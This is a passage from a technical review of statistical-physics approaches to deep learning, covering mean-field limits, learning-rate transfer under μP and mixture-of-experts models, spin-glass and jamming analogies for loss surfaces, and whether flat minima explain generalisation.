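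Real networks have finitely many neurons. If N neurons are independent draws from ρ and their contributions to an output have variance v, the output has variance v/N, which adds v/N to the expected squared error. A typical output is wrong by an amount of order 1/√N, but the loss is wrong only by an amount of order 1/N. Trained neurons are not quite independent, since each responds to the others, and the learning rate is not infinitely small. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) cites bounds on the resulting distance between SGD and the density equation, which later work made independent of the number of inputs. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality* (2024) addresses the noisy case with N neurons, where the log-Sobolev constant does not get worse as N grows.

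### One representative neuron

The density equation covers a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, large random matrices connect the hidden layers, and training uses each matrix both to pass signals forwards and to pass gradients backwards. Dynamical mean-field theory deals with this by following one representative neuron. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) derive the theory first for a simple system of N units. The units influence each other through symmetric random couplings of size about 1/√N, and each unit i also receives an external push jᵢ(t).

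1. Add one new unit, h₀, with random couplings to all the others.
2. Ignore for a moment that h₀ affects the others. Their combined influence on h₀ is then a sum of many independent terms, so it acts as normally distributed noise u(t). This noise has a memory, because the other units change gradually. Its covariance between times t and t′ is C(t, t′), the average of h(t)h(t′) over all units.
3. Now include the effect of h₀. It disturbs each of the other units by about 1/√N, and each returns about 1/√N of its disturbance. There are N such echoes of size 1/N, so their sum does not vanish. It depends on R(t, t′), the average response of a unit at time t to a small push at an earlier time t′.
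4. Since the new unit is no different from the rest, every unit obeys

dh/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t, t′) h(t′) dt′ + j(t).

The functions C and R must equal the averages that this equation produces. One can find them numerically by starting with a guess, simulating the single unit many times, recalculating the averages and repeating until they stop changing.

The integral is the time-dependent counterpart of the feedback that the TAP equations subtract. If the couplings in the two directions were independent, the feedback terms would have random signs and cancel. They don't cancel in a trained network, because the gradients pass backwards through the same weights as the signals. This feedback could be left out of the early theory of gradients in random networks, but a theory of training has to include it.

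Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, applied the method to networks of any depth that learn features. They tracked the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The singular values of a random matrix fill a continuous band. Training pushes a few out of the band, and these outliers correspond to the directions the network has learned. The equations accurately predicted the outliers of a tanh network with three hidden layers. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the band stayed in place while the outliers moved, and a network of width 256 behaved much like one of width 2,048. Infinite width can therefore be a good approximation for networks of ordinary size, at least on an easy task.

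### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

The most useful result of this theory is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider. A developer can find the best learning rate for a small model by training it many times, but can seldom afford to do this with a large one. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as the width grows, so the small model's value is too high for the large model.

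Each unit in a hidden layer of width N receives a sum of N weighted inputs. The initial weights have random signs, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √N. Initial weights proportional to 1/√N therefore keep the sum at a constant size. A gradient step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of these changes add up and their sum grows as N. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the learning rate should be proportional to 1/N. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the initial weights should shrink by a factor of 4 and the learning rate by a factor of 16.

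Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for every layer and called them the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It extends the 1/N scaling to deep networks and lets every layer learn as fast as it can without the signals growing with width. In 2022 Yang, Hu and others used μP to tune a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model.

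*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extended the rules to an architecture that many large language models now use. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The rules must therefore also cover changes in the number of experts and the width of each. Jiang and colleagues tuned a base model that used 38 million weights per token, then varied the width, the depth, the number of experts and the size of the experts. The best learning rate and initial scale stayed nearly the same in models with 51 million to about 2 billion weights in total, all trained on 1 billion tokens.

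Under their rules, doubling the model's width halves the learning rates of the router and the experts. Doubling only the hidden width of each expert halves the learning rate and initial size of its output weights. Adding experts requires no changes if the router still uses the same fraction of them. The best settings probably change with that fraction, because an expert that receives a tenth of the tokens learns from batches a tenth as large. The rules also don't specify constant factors, and Jiang and colleagues found that training was more sensitive to these factors than it is in ordinary models.

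Simple counting arguments like the one above can produce the exponents, but they cannot show that a large model approaches a definite limit, or that this limit is the same for all expert sizes. Jiang and colleagues needed dynamical mean-field theory to show both. Their theory has three levels of averaging, in which each layer's output averages over experts and each expert's output averages over its neurons.

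### Why the transfer works

A learning rate tuned on a small model can be good enough for a larger one, and the existence of an infinite-width limit does not by itself explain why. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) compares the gap between the best loss at width N and at infinite width with the loss added by using the width-N learning rate in the infinitely wide network. For a fixed number of training steps, the best learning rate at width N is off by about 1/√N. Small changes near the best learning rate barely affect the loss, so the added loss is proportional to the square of this error, or 1/N. The gap in the best loss is larger, at about 1/√N. Ignoring constants, the best loss at width 10,000 is 0.01 worse than at infinite width, while using the smaller network's learning rate in the infinitely wide one adds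 only 0.0001.

For longer training, the proof requires the number of steps to grow more slowly than √N. At a width of 10,000, √N is 100, while the small models of Jiang and colleagues had a width of 512 and trained for 2,000 steps. Transfer therefore works far outside the range that the theorem covers. The theorem also applies only to a linear network with one trainable layer. Even for that network, transfer is not efficient in Sakai and Imaizumi's sense if the data vary equally in all directions, because the added loss is then as large as the difference in the best loss.

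Lauditi and colleagues offer a more physical explanation. The steepest direction of the loss surface sets the largest stable learning rate, so a learning rate should carry over if this direction develops the same way at every width. In deep linear networks, it largely did under μP but not under the scaling that keeps the kernel fixed. They add that no complete theory yet explains transfer when the loss differs considerably between widths, as it does in practice.

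### Limits of the theory

The exact equations take a lot of computation to solve. In the theory of Lauditi and colleagues, the functions C and R have an entry for every pair of training examples and every pair of steps. A run of 1,000 steps with 100 examples each has 100,000 combinations of example and step, so each function needs 10 billion entries per layer. Training the network is usually easier. The equations are more useful for showing which quantities stay the same as a network grows.

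The order of the limits also matters. If the width goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, the network can fit every example, and the theory gives no reason for it to improve as it gets wider. Large language models are trained on far more tokens than they have units in a layer, and their loss falls steadily with size. A theory of this regime has to let width and data grow together. Lauditi and colleagues solved such a limit for deep linear networks. They also found that a few outlying singular values describe the weights well only when the network has few outputs. In ImageNet classifiers and GPT-type language models, which have a thousand or more outputs, training reshaped the whole band of singular values.

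Depth raises a similar problem. To keep the signals in a very deep residual network from growing, one can divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. Both choices have a well-defined limit, but Simon and colleagues report that they lead to qualitatively different solutions and that it isn't clear which matters more.

Most solvable models also assume unstructured data, such as independent random numbers. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from a more realistic assumption about the kernel. Its eigenfunctions are patterns from which it can build any target function, and in many real datasets the eigenvalue of the k-th pattern falls roughly as k^(−1−α). With P examples and noise of temperature κ, an infinitely wide network in the fixed-kernel regime learns a fraction

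λ / (λ + κ/P)

of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. It therefore learns roughly the first (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)) patterns and misses the rest. If α = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of patterns it learns.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add weak corrections, such as those for finite width, and use the renormalisation group, a method from the theory of phase transitions. They repeatedly remove the patterns that the network cannot learn, rescale what remains and calculate how the corrections change. In this picture, settings carry over from a small dataset to a large one when the two systems lie on the same rescaling path. The calculation connects realistic data with scaling laws but stays close to the regime in which features hardly change.

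### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginning of a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe the course of training using averages over many weights and examples, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite limits, simple empirical laws, rules for settings such as the learning rate, and the similar internal representations that different networks develop. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology.

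Much of this programme depends on the discretisation hypothesis, the idea that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model on a coarse grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size should save computation but usually make the results worse. A benefit that only finite size could provide would refute the hypothesis. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

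Critics often object that decades of such theory have had little influence on the most capable models. Simon and colleagues concede that developers still find most of their methods by trial and error, and they expect a theory of large language models to take a long time. They reply that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. Their best example is the rules for scaling the learning rate, but it is less impressive because counting how N terms add up already gives the main exponents. The mixture-of-experts work supports their reply better, because the full theory justified a rule about expert size that counting could not.

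Another objection is that a theory of data is missing. The equations for a wide network are the same whether it is trained on English text or on random labels, so the difference between the two resulting models must come from the data. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and count it as part of the project. A language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its computation, and they propose a decisive test: a successful theory should predict the exponents from the dataset and architecture before training. No current theory can do this reliably in realistic settings.

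## Is the loss surface of a neural network like a spin glass?

In the mean-field limit, the loss of a wide network is convex in the density of its neurons. It isn't convex in the individual weights, and may have many local minima as a function of them. The energy of a spin glass has exponentially many local minima, and a search that only goes downhill ends far from the lowest one in some models and close to it in others. Whether neural networks resemble spin glasses therefore bears on why training works.

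### Turning a network into a spin glass

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) derives a spin glass from a network with H layers of weights, one output and rectified linear units. Such a unit is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero, so the network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input value times the H weights along it if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Choromanska and colleagues then make five assumptions.

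1. The input values on different paths are independent normal random numbers.
2. Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
3. Many weights are redundant, so Λ distinct weights can stand in for all of them.
4. Every product of H distinct weights appears about equally often in the sum.
5. The sum of the squared weights is constant.

Apart from constants, the loss is then

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) wᵢ₁ ⋯ wᵢ_H, with Σ wᵢ² = Λ,

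where the X are independent normal random numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, in which the spins are continuous and each random coupling joins H of them instead of two.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already counted the critical points of this function, the points where its gradient is zero. When Λ is large, practically all local minima lie in a narrow band of energies. For H = 3 the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, while the energy at a random point is close to zero on this scale. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima. The next layer also contains saddle points with one downhill direction, the layer above that adds saddle points with two, and so on. Above the band, critical points are almost always saddle points with very many downhill directions.

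Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD on a large network passes the high saddles and stops in the band. For H = 3, any minimum in the band is within 1.5% of the global minimum. Reaching the global minimum from one of these would take exponentially long, because the barriers grow in proportion to Λ, and would lower the loss only slightly.

To test the idea, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Test losses varied less between runs in wider networks, just as energies varied less in larger simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 in the narrowest networks to 0.41 in the widest, so finding the lowest training loss was less useful in wide networks. These results fit the spin-glass model but are weak evidence for it, because averages over many units would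 fluctuate less in wider networks even if the model were wrong.

### What the assumptions leave out

Choromanska and colleagues called some of their assumptions possibly unrealistic, and the first two are false. The model gives every path its own independent input value, but a network with 100 pixels and 500 hidden units has 50,000 paths and only 100 input values. The model also assumes that paths switch on independently of the input and weights. In a real network, the input and weights together determine which paths are active, and this makes the network nonlinear. Averaging over paths that switch on independently leaves an output that is linear in the input.

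Two further omissions seem to me more serious for the comparison.

The correct labels drop out of the formula, so the model has the same loss surface for real labels and for random ones. The number of training examples doesn't appear either, so the model can't be used to tell whether a network can fit its training set.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to rectified linear units but still called the other assumptions very strong. Huang and Deng note that nobody has verified variable independence or redundancy for practical architectures. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently given up deriving such equivalences and instead use spin glasses as simple rough surfaces for studying gradient descent.

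### Ageing during training

Even if the derivation fails, the loss surface might still behave like that of a glass. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, tested this with a standard measurement from glass physics. After sudden cooling, a glass keeps changing, but more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing. To detect it, one records the state after a waiting time t_w and measures how far the system has moved after a further time t:

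Δ(t_w, t) = (1/M) Σ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²,

where M is the number of weights. In equilibrium Δ depends only on t. In an ageing system, a longer wait makes the later movement slower.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network, ranging from a small convolutional network to an 18-layer residual network with 20 million weights, at a constant learning rate and compared them with the spherical spin glass for H = 3. The loss hardly changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time while the weights aged. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. The curves for different waiting times then coincided when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, as they would for a particle diffusing on a flat surface. The residual network was not trained long enough to show this last stage clearly.

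The spin glass also aged, but its aging never stopped, and its energy levelled off above the lowest minima. Unlike those of the large networks, its displacement curves had a plateau, a sign that the system stays in a small region for a while before it moves on.

Ageing doesn't require barriers. If a single weight w descends the gradient of the loss w⁴, then dw/dt = −4w³, and after a long time w ≈ 1/√(8t), so w halves each time t quadruples. Halving w takes another 300 units of time from t = 100 and another 30,000 from t = 10,000, although the surface has one minimum and no barrier. In the quadratic bowl w², halving w always takes the same time. Baity-Jesi and colleagues likewise attributed the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, partly because they saw ageing in a network with one very wide hidden layer, where theory suggests there are no barriers.

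They then cut that hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, too few to fit the training images. The loss levelled off above zero, and the displacement curves now showed both a plateau and ageing, as in the spin glass. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjectured that a phase transition separates the two kinds of network.

### Paths between solutions

High barriers separate the deep minima of a spin glass. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for routes around such barriers between separately trained image classifiers. They joined two networks with a chain of intermediate ones and treated the chain as an elastic band. Gradient descent moved the intermediate networks at right angles to the band to lower their loss, and the algorithm added more networks wherever the loss along the chain was still high. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,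 the training loss along the final paths stayed almost the same as at the ends, while the test error rose slightly.

A small example shows how spare units can create such a path. Let φ be the response function of a rectified linear unit, and suppose a network with two hidden units must compute |x| = φ(x) + φ(−x). In one solution the first unit computes φ(x) and the second φ(−x), and in another they swap roles. Halfway along the straight line between these solutions, both input weights are zero and so is the output. No other path keeps the output correct either, because one unit's input weight would have to pass through zero.

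If the network has two more units with output weights of zero, their input weights can change without affecting the output, so these units can come to compute φ(x) and φ(−x). The output weights of the first pair can then fall from 1 to 0 while those of the second pair rise from 0 to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. The first two units can now exchange functions by changing their input weights, and their output weights can return to 1 as those of the second pair fall back to 0. The loss is zero all along this path.

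Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that, in a sufficiently overparameterised network with piecewise-linear units, all global minima belong to one connected set. Milder overparameterisation is not always enough. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) gives an example of an overparameterised two-layer network with solutions that are not connected by any low-loss path. In the experiments in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), barriers also remained at some widths and batch sizes.

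The swap in the example is a permutation of hidden units. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings, all of which compute the same function. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes a 2021 hypothesis that even the straight line between two trained networks has low loss once their units are in matching order. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa found such lines between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 when the networks were wide enough. Many minima that look separate are therefore relabelled versions of the same region.

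SGD may not follow a path even if the loss along it is low. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) measured the curvature along low-loss paths between residual networks and found that it rose steeply away from the ends. If mini-batch noise acted as a uniform temperature T, this rise would create a barrier in the free energy F = L + (T/2) ln det H. Doubling the curvature in 1,000 directions would raise F by about 347T, even if the loss L stayed the same.

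To observe the effect, Di Carlo and colleagues started networks partway along a path and moved them back onto it after every 15 steps of SGD. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. They drifted faster with small batches and high learning rates, as expected if noise causes the drift. Without the correction, SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment does not show how unconstrained training would move between solutions.

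In a second experiment, pairs of networks shared the first part of training and then saw the data in different orders. As the split came later in training, the loss barrier on the straight line between them shrank quickly, but the bump in curvature lasted longer.

### Dense clusters in binary networks

In the binary perceptron, typical solutions are isolated, but some algorithms appear to find rare regions where solutions are dense. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews how physicists study these regions.

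Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the N weights. The local entropy of w is (1/N) ln 𝒩(w, d). To find dense regions in the calculation, one gives each solution w a statistical weight of

𝒩(w, d)^y

instead of counting all solutions equally. The parameter y works like an inverse temperature, and a higher value favours denser regions.

Suppose that 2^300 solutions each have 2^10 others at the chosen distance, and that another 2^200 solutions each have 2^150. A solution picked at random has a probability of about 2^(−100) of being in the second group. At y = 1, where each solution is weighted by its number of neighbours at that distance, the groups have total weights of 2^310 and 2^350, so the second dominates. The ordinary replica calculation describes the first group because it weights all solutions equally, but an algorithm may favour the second.

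Dense clusters exist at every load below the perceptron's capacity of 0.833 random patterns per weight. The densest clusters appear to form one connected region up to a load of about 0.77. Above that, the calculation suggests that they break apart, and Zecchina and Perrupato report a conjecture that learning becomes hard even for the best algorithms. When a teacher supplies the labels, the corresponding threshold is about 1.1 examples per weight.

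A related model, with a fixed random first layer and a trainable second layer of binary weights, connects these clusters to overparameterisation. For a fixed training set, solutions appear once the network has enough units, but the dense clusters merge only after more units are added. Between these two sizes, solutions existed but none of the tested algorithms found them. Extra units therefore help even after a network is large enough to fit its training set in principle.

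### Searching for dense regions

If y is a whole number, 𝒩(w, d)^y counts the ways to choose y solutions at that distance from w. This suggests running several copies of a network with an attraction that keeps them close. The copies can all have a low loss only where good solutions are dense. In 2016 Carlo Baldassi and others tried this with simulated annealing on the binary perceptron. The time to find a solution grew exponentially with the number of weights for ordinary annealing, but only roughly polynomially for the coupled copies.

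For continuous weights, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the count with an integral:

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′.

F is large where much of the volume around w has a low loss, and γ sets the size of this neighbourhood. The gradient of F is γ(⟨w′⟩ − w), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of nearby weights under the distribution inside the integral. The algorithm estimates this average with a short run of Langevin dynamics and then moves w towards it.

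At the bottom of a one-dimensional quadratic basin with loss L₀ and curvature λ, −F equals L₀ + ½ ln(λ + γ) plus a constant. For a narrow basin with L₀ = 0 and λ = 100 and a wide one with L₀ = 1 and λ = 1, the values at γ = 1, without the constant, are 2.31 and 1.35, so the algorithm favors the wide basin despite its higher loss. At γ = 1,000 they are 3.50 and 4.45, so it favors the narrow basin, because F now depends only on the immediate surroundings.

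In early tests on CIFAR-10, Entropy-SGD did no better than ordinary SGD, with a test error of about 7.8% compared with 7.7%. In 2020 Fabrizio Pittorino and others tested Entropy-SGD and a version of SGD with coupled copies on more recent image networks, and reported consistently lower test errors than with ordinary SGD.

### Fitting and jamming

Jamming is a closer physical counterpart to fitting a training set than a spin glass is. Imagine soft particles that repel each other only when they overlap. At low density they can avoid all overlaps, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density they can't, and the packing becomes rigid. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared this with a network whose loss on an example is

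½ max(0, 1 − yf)²,

where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f is the output. An example contributes nothing once the network classifies it with enough margin, just as two particles contribute nothing once they are apart. Adding examples or removing weights has the same effect as packing the particles more tightly.

A counting argument limits where the transition can occur. At a local minimum with positive loss, the unfitted examples hold the N weights in place, and their number must be at least some fraction C₀ of N. There are only n examples in total, so no such minimum can exist if N exceeds n/C₀. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives n/C₀ as an upper bound on the number of weights at the transition.

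In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen measured the transition in networks with six hidden layers, trained to separate odd from even digits in 60,000 MNIST images. At about 0.18 weights per example, or roughly 11,000 weights, the final loss dropped from around 10^(−2) to around 10^(−10). Some larger networks still failed to reach zero loss, depending on their initial weights.

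Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* that test error peaks at the jamming transition, and that early stopping removes this peak, which is the peak of double descent.

### Glassy behaviour at a known temperature

Mini-batch noise changes during training, which complicates comparison with a glass at a fixed temperature. Kerr Winter and Janssen avoided this problem by switching from SGD to Langevin dynamics after some initial training. They looked for several typical features of glasses, including caging, in which neighbours temporarily trap a particle.

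| Feature of a glass | Too few weights, or weight decay | Overparameterised, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation time diverges at a positive temperature | No | No |
| Caging | No | No |
| Ageing | Yes, at low temperature | No |
| Separate groups of fast and slow weights | Yes, at low temperature | On MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 |

In the overparameterised networks, the time the weights took to move a given distance was proportional to 1/T, as in free diffusion. The fraction of weights still near their earlier values fell roughly as t^(−0.48). This is close to t^(−0.5), which is predicted both by a simplified theory of glasses and, at long times, by independent diffusion of the weights, so the agreement is not evidence of glassy behaviour.

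The networks with too few weights aged, which agrees with the results of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, but the evidence for trapping is less consistent. Kerr Winter and Janssen saw only a small plateau in the displacement, and it also appeared at zero temperature, so it did not come from thermal motion inside a cage. All the networks tested slowed during the descent, but ageing after the loss has settled seems to require too few weights or a penalty on their size.

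Results from a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, complicate this division. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer transformer to compute (x² + y) mod 67, a task that produces grokking. They copied the network at various times, added tiny random disturbances and later compared the copies' weights. Copies made at the start drifted apart in two steps, with a plateau while the network had memorised its training set but did not yet generalise. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for much longer, which Chan and colleagues interpret as ageing.

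They then adapted a method from simulations of glasses, in which swapping particles speeds up relaxation. Whenever the path of the weights became too straight, they randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within a layer. The network generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with 3,000 for standard training with weight decay. Adding strong random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

The experiment shows that disturbing the weights can shorten the delay, but it doesn't show that a glassy trap caused the delay. Earlier work on the same task found no barrier in loss or entropy between memorising and generalising. A slow, steady drift under weight decay would also keep copies similar, and it would explain why the weights moved in nearly straight lines during the delay. The weights also kept slowing down after the network had generalised, so slow movement alone doesn't show that a network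 is stuck at a poor solution.

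## Does training noise explain why networks generalise?

A large network can fit its training set with many different settings of the weights, and some of these do badly on new examples. All the settings that fit have nearly the same training loss, so a low loss doesn't explain why training usually ends at one that generalises. A popular explanation from statistical mechanics is that mini-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they reach a flat one, and that flat minima generalise better.

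In thermal equilibrium, flat minima are more probable than equally deep sharp ones because they take up more volume. By the free-energy formula for basins, a minimum with a curvature of 1 in each of ten directions is 10^10 times as probable at low temperature as an equally deep one with a curvature of 100 in each. Smith and Le, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), relate this to Bayesian statistics, where the probability that a sample from the posterior lies in a given minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum.

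The usual argument for better generalisation is that the loss surface for new data resembles the training surface but is shifted slightly. If the shift is 0.1 along some direction, the loss at the old minimum rises by 0.005 if the curvature in that direction is 1, and by 0.5 if it is 100.

### Large batches and sharp minima

The best-known evidence comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with the optimiser Adam, once with mini-batches of 256 examples and once with mini-batches containing 10% of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss they could find within a small box around the final weights.

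| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
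| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had learned the training data. Keskar and colleagues also saved a copy of a network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training, then continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs still ended at sharp minima and generalised poorly, while later copies did better. They concluded that small-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large-batch noise is too weak to do so.

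But a larger batch also means fewer steps per epoch. Hoffer and colleagues tested whether this explains the generalisation gap in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they found that the gap came from the small number of updates and that more updates could close it. The survey also reports ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. Those runs raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which kept η/b, and so the supposed temperature, unchanged. The ImageNet result is therefore consistent with the thermal explanation.

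### How quickly the weights leave a minimum

Under uniform noise at temperature T, the weights escape from a minimum at a rate proportional to exp(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the barrier. This is the Arrhenius law from chemistry. With a barrier of 0.1, lowering T from 0.01 to 0.005 makes escape about 22,000 times rarer. Curvature has a weaker effect. If the minimum's curvature in one direction is 100 times as large, the weights escape only ten times as fast, although such factors multiply over many directions.

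Mini-batch noise is stronger in steep directions, and it also grows with the loss. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, calculated the consequences for squared loss. In a direction of curvature h, their approximation gives an effective temperature of ηhL/b, so the temperature rises as the weights climb. Let L₀ be the loss at the minimum and Lₛ the loss at the saddle, the lowest point on the barrier. For uniform noise, the exponent in the Arrhenius law is ΔL/T. Here one has to add up dL/T along the climb, which gives (b/ηh) ln(Lₛ/L₀), and the exponential becomes a power:

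**escape rate ≈ (√(h|hₛ|)/2π) · (Lₛ/L₀)^(−(b/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)).**

In this formula hₛ is the curvature across the saddle, and n is the number of steep directions at the minimum. The escape rate depends on the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum, not on their difference. If b = 1, η = 0.01, h = 10 and n = 2, the power is −10. A barrier of height 0.1 above a minimum with loss 0.1 then reduces the escape rate by a factor of 1,024. The same barrier above a minimum with loss 0.01 reduces it by a factor of 26 billion. Doubling the curvature h changes the power to −5, which reduces the factor of 1,024 to 32. SGD therefore leaves sharp minima much sooner than flat ones, as the thermal explanation requires.

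But at a perfect fit, L₀ and the escape rate are both zero, no matter how sharp the minimum is. If the formula is right, noise can only affect which minimum training reaches before the network has fitted its training set.

Mori and colleagues confirmed that the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. To test the escape rate, they trained a network with ten hidden units on 10,000 MNIST digits until its loss settled near 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds. The times followed the predicted power law with n = 9, which they chose to fit the data, though the measured curvatures suggested about 10. Because it is hard to tell when a real network crosses a barrier, they tested how the loss climbs within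 a basin and did not test whether the weights reach a flatter one.

### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues questioned the link between flatness and generalisation. A rectified linear unit's output doubles when its input doubles, so multiplying its input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged.

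Suppose a network aφ(wx) has to compute φ(x), where φ is the rectified linear function and the positive inputs have a mean square of 1. The network fits perfectly whenever a and w are positive and aw = 1. The largest curvature of the squared loss there is a² + w², which is 2 when a = w = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and w = 0.1. Both networks produce the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

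Measuring volume instead of curvature doesn't solve the problem. The region of low loss around the curve aw = 1 narrows as a grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a rectified network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. A penalty on large weights makes the volume finite, but the comparison between minima then depends on the penalty.

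Sharpness could still predict test error among the networks that ordinary training produces, since training may never reach such lopsided settings.

### Sharpness as a predictor of test error

Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem by changing each weight by up to a fixed percentage of its size. In the two-weight example, this measure depends only on the product aw. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compared adaptive sharpness with test error in several large collections of trained networks.

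Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual pictures such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, error rates on one set of test sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, yet no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

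Some of these networks did not fit their training data closely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

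Part of the reason is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. A high rate tends to give flatter solutions, and it often helps a network that starts from random weights. But in fine-tuning, a high rate can damage useful features the network already has. The early batch-size experiments may therefore have found a correlation between flatness and accuracy because they varied one training setting in a situation where both happened to rise together.

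Sharpness also depends on the task. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As the circles moved closer together, the solutions became sharper, although every network still classified all test points correctly. Random labels produced much sharper solutions that generalised badly. Sharpness can therefore come from memorising or from a narrow gap between classes. In their image classifiers, weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima and better accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation often did too, although it is designed to find flat minima.

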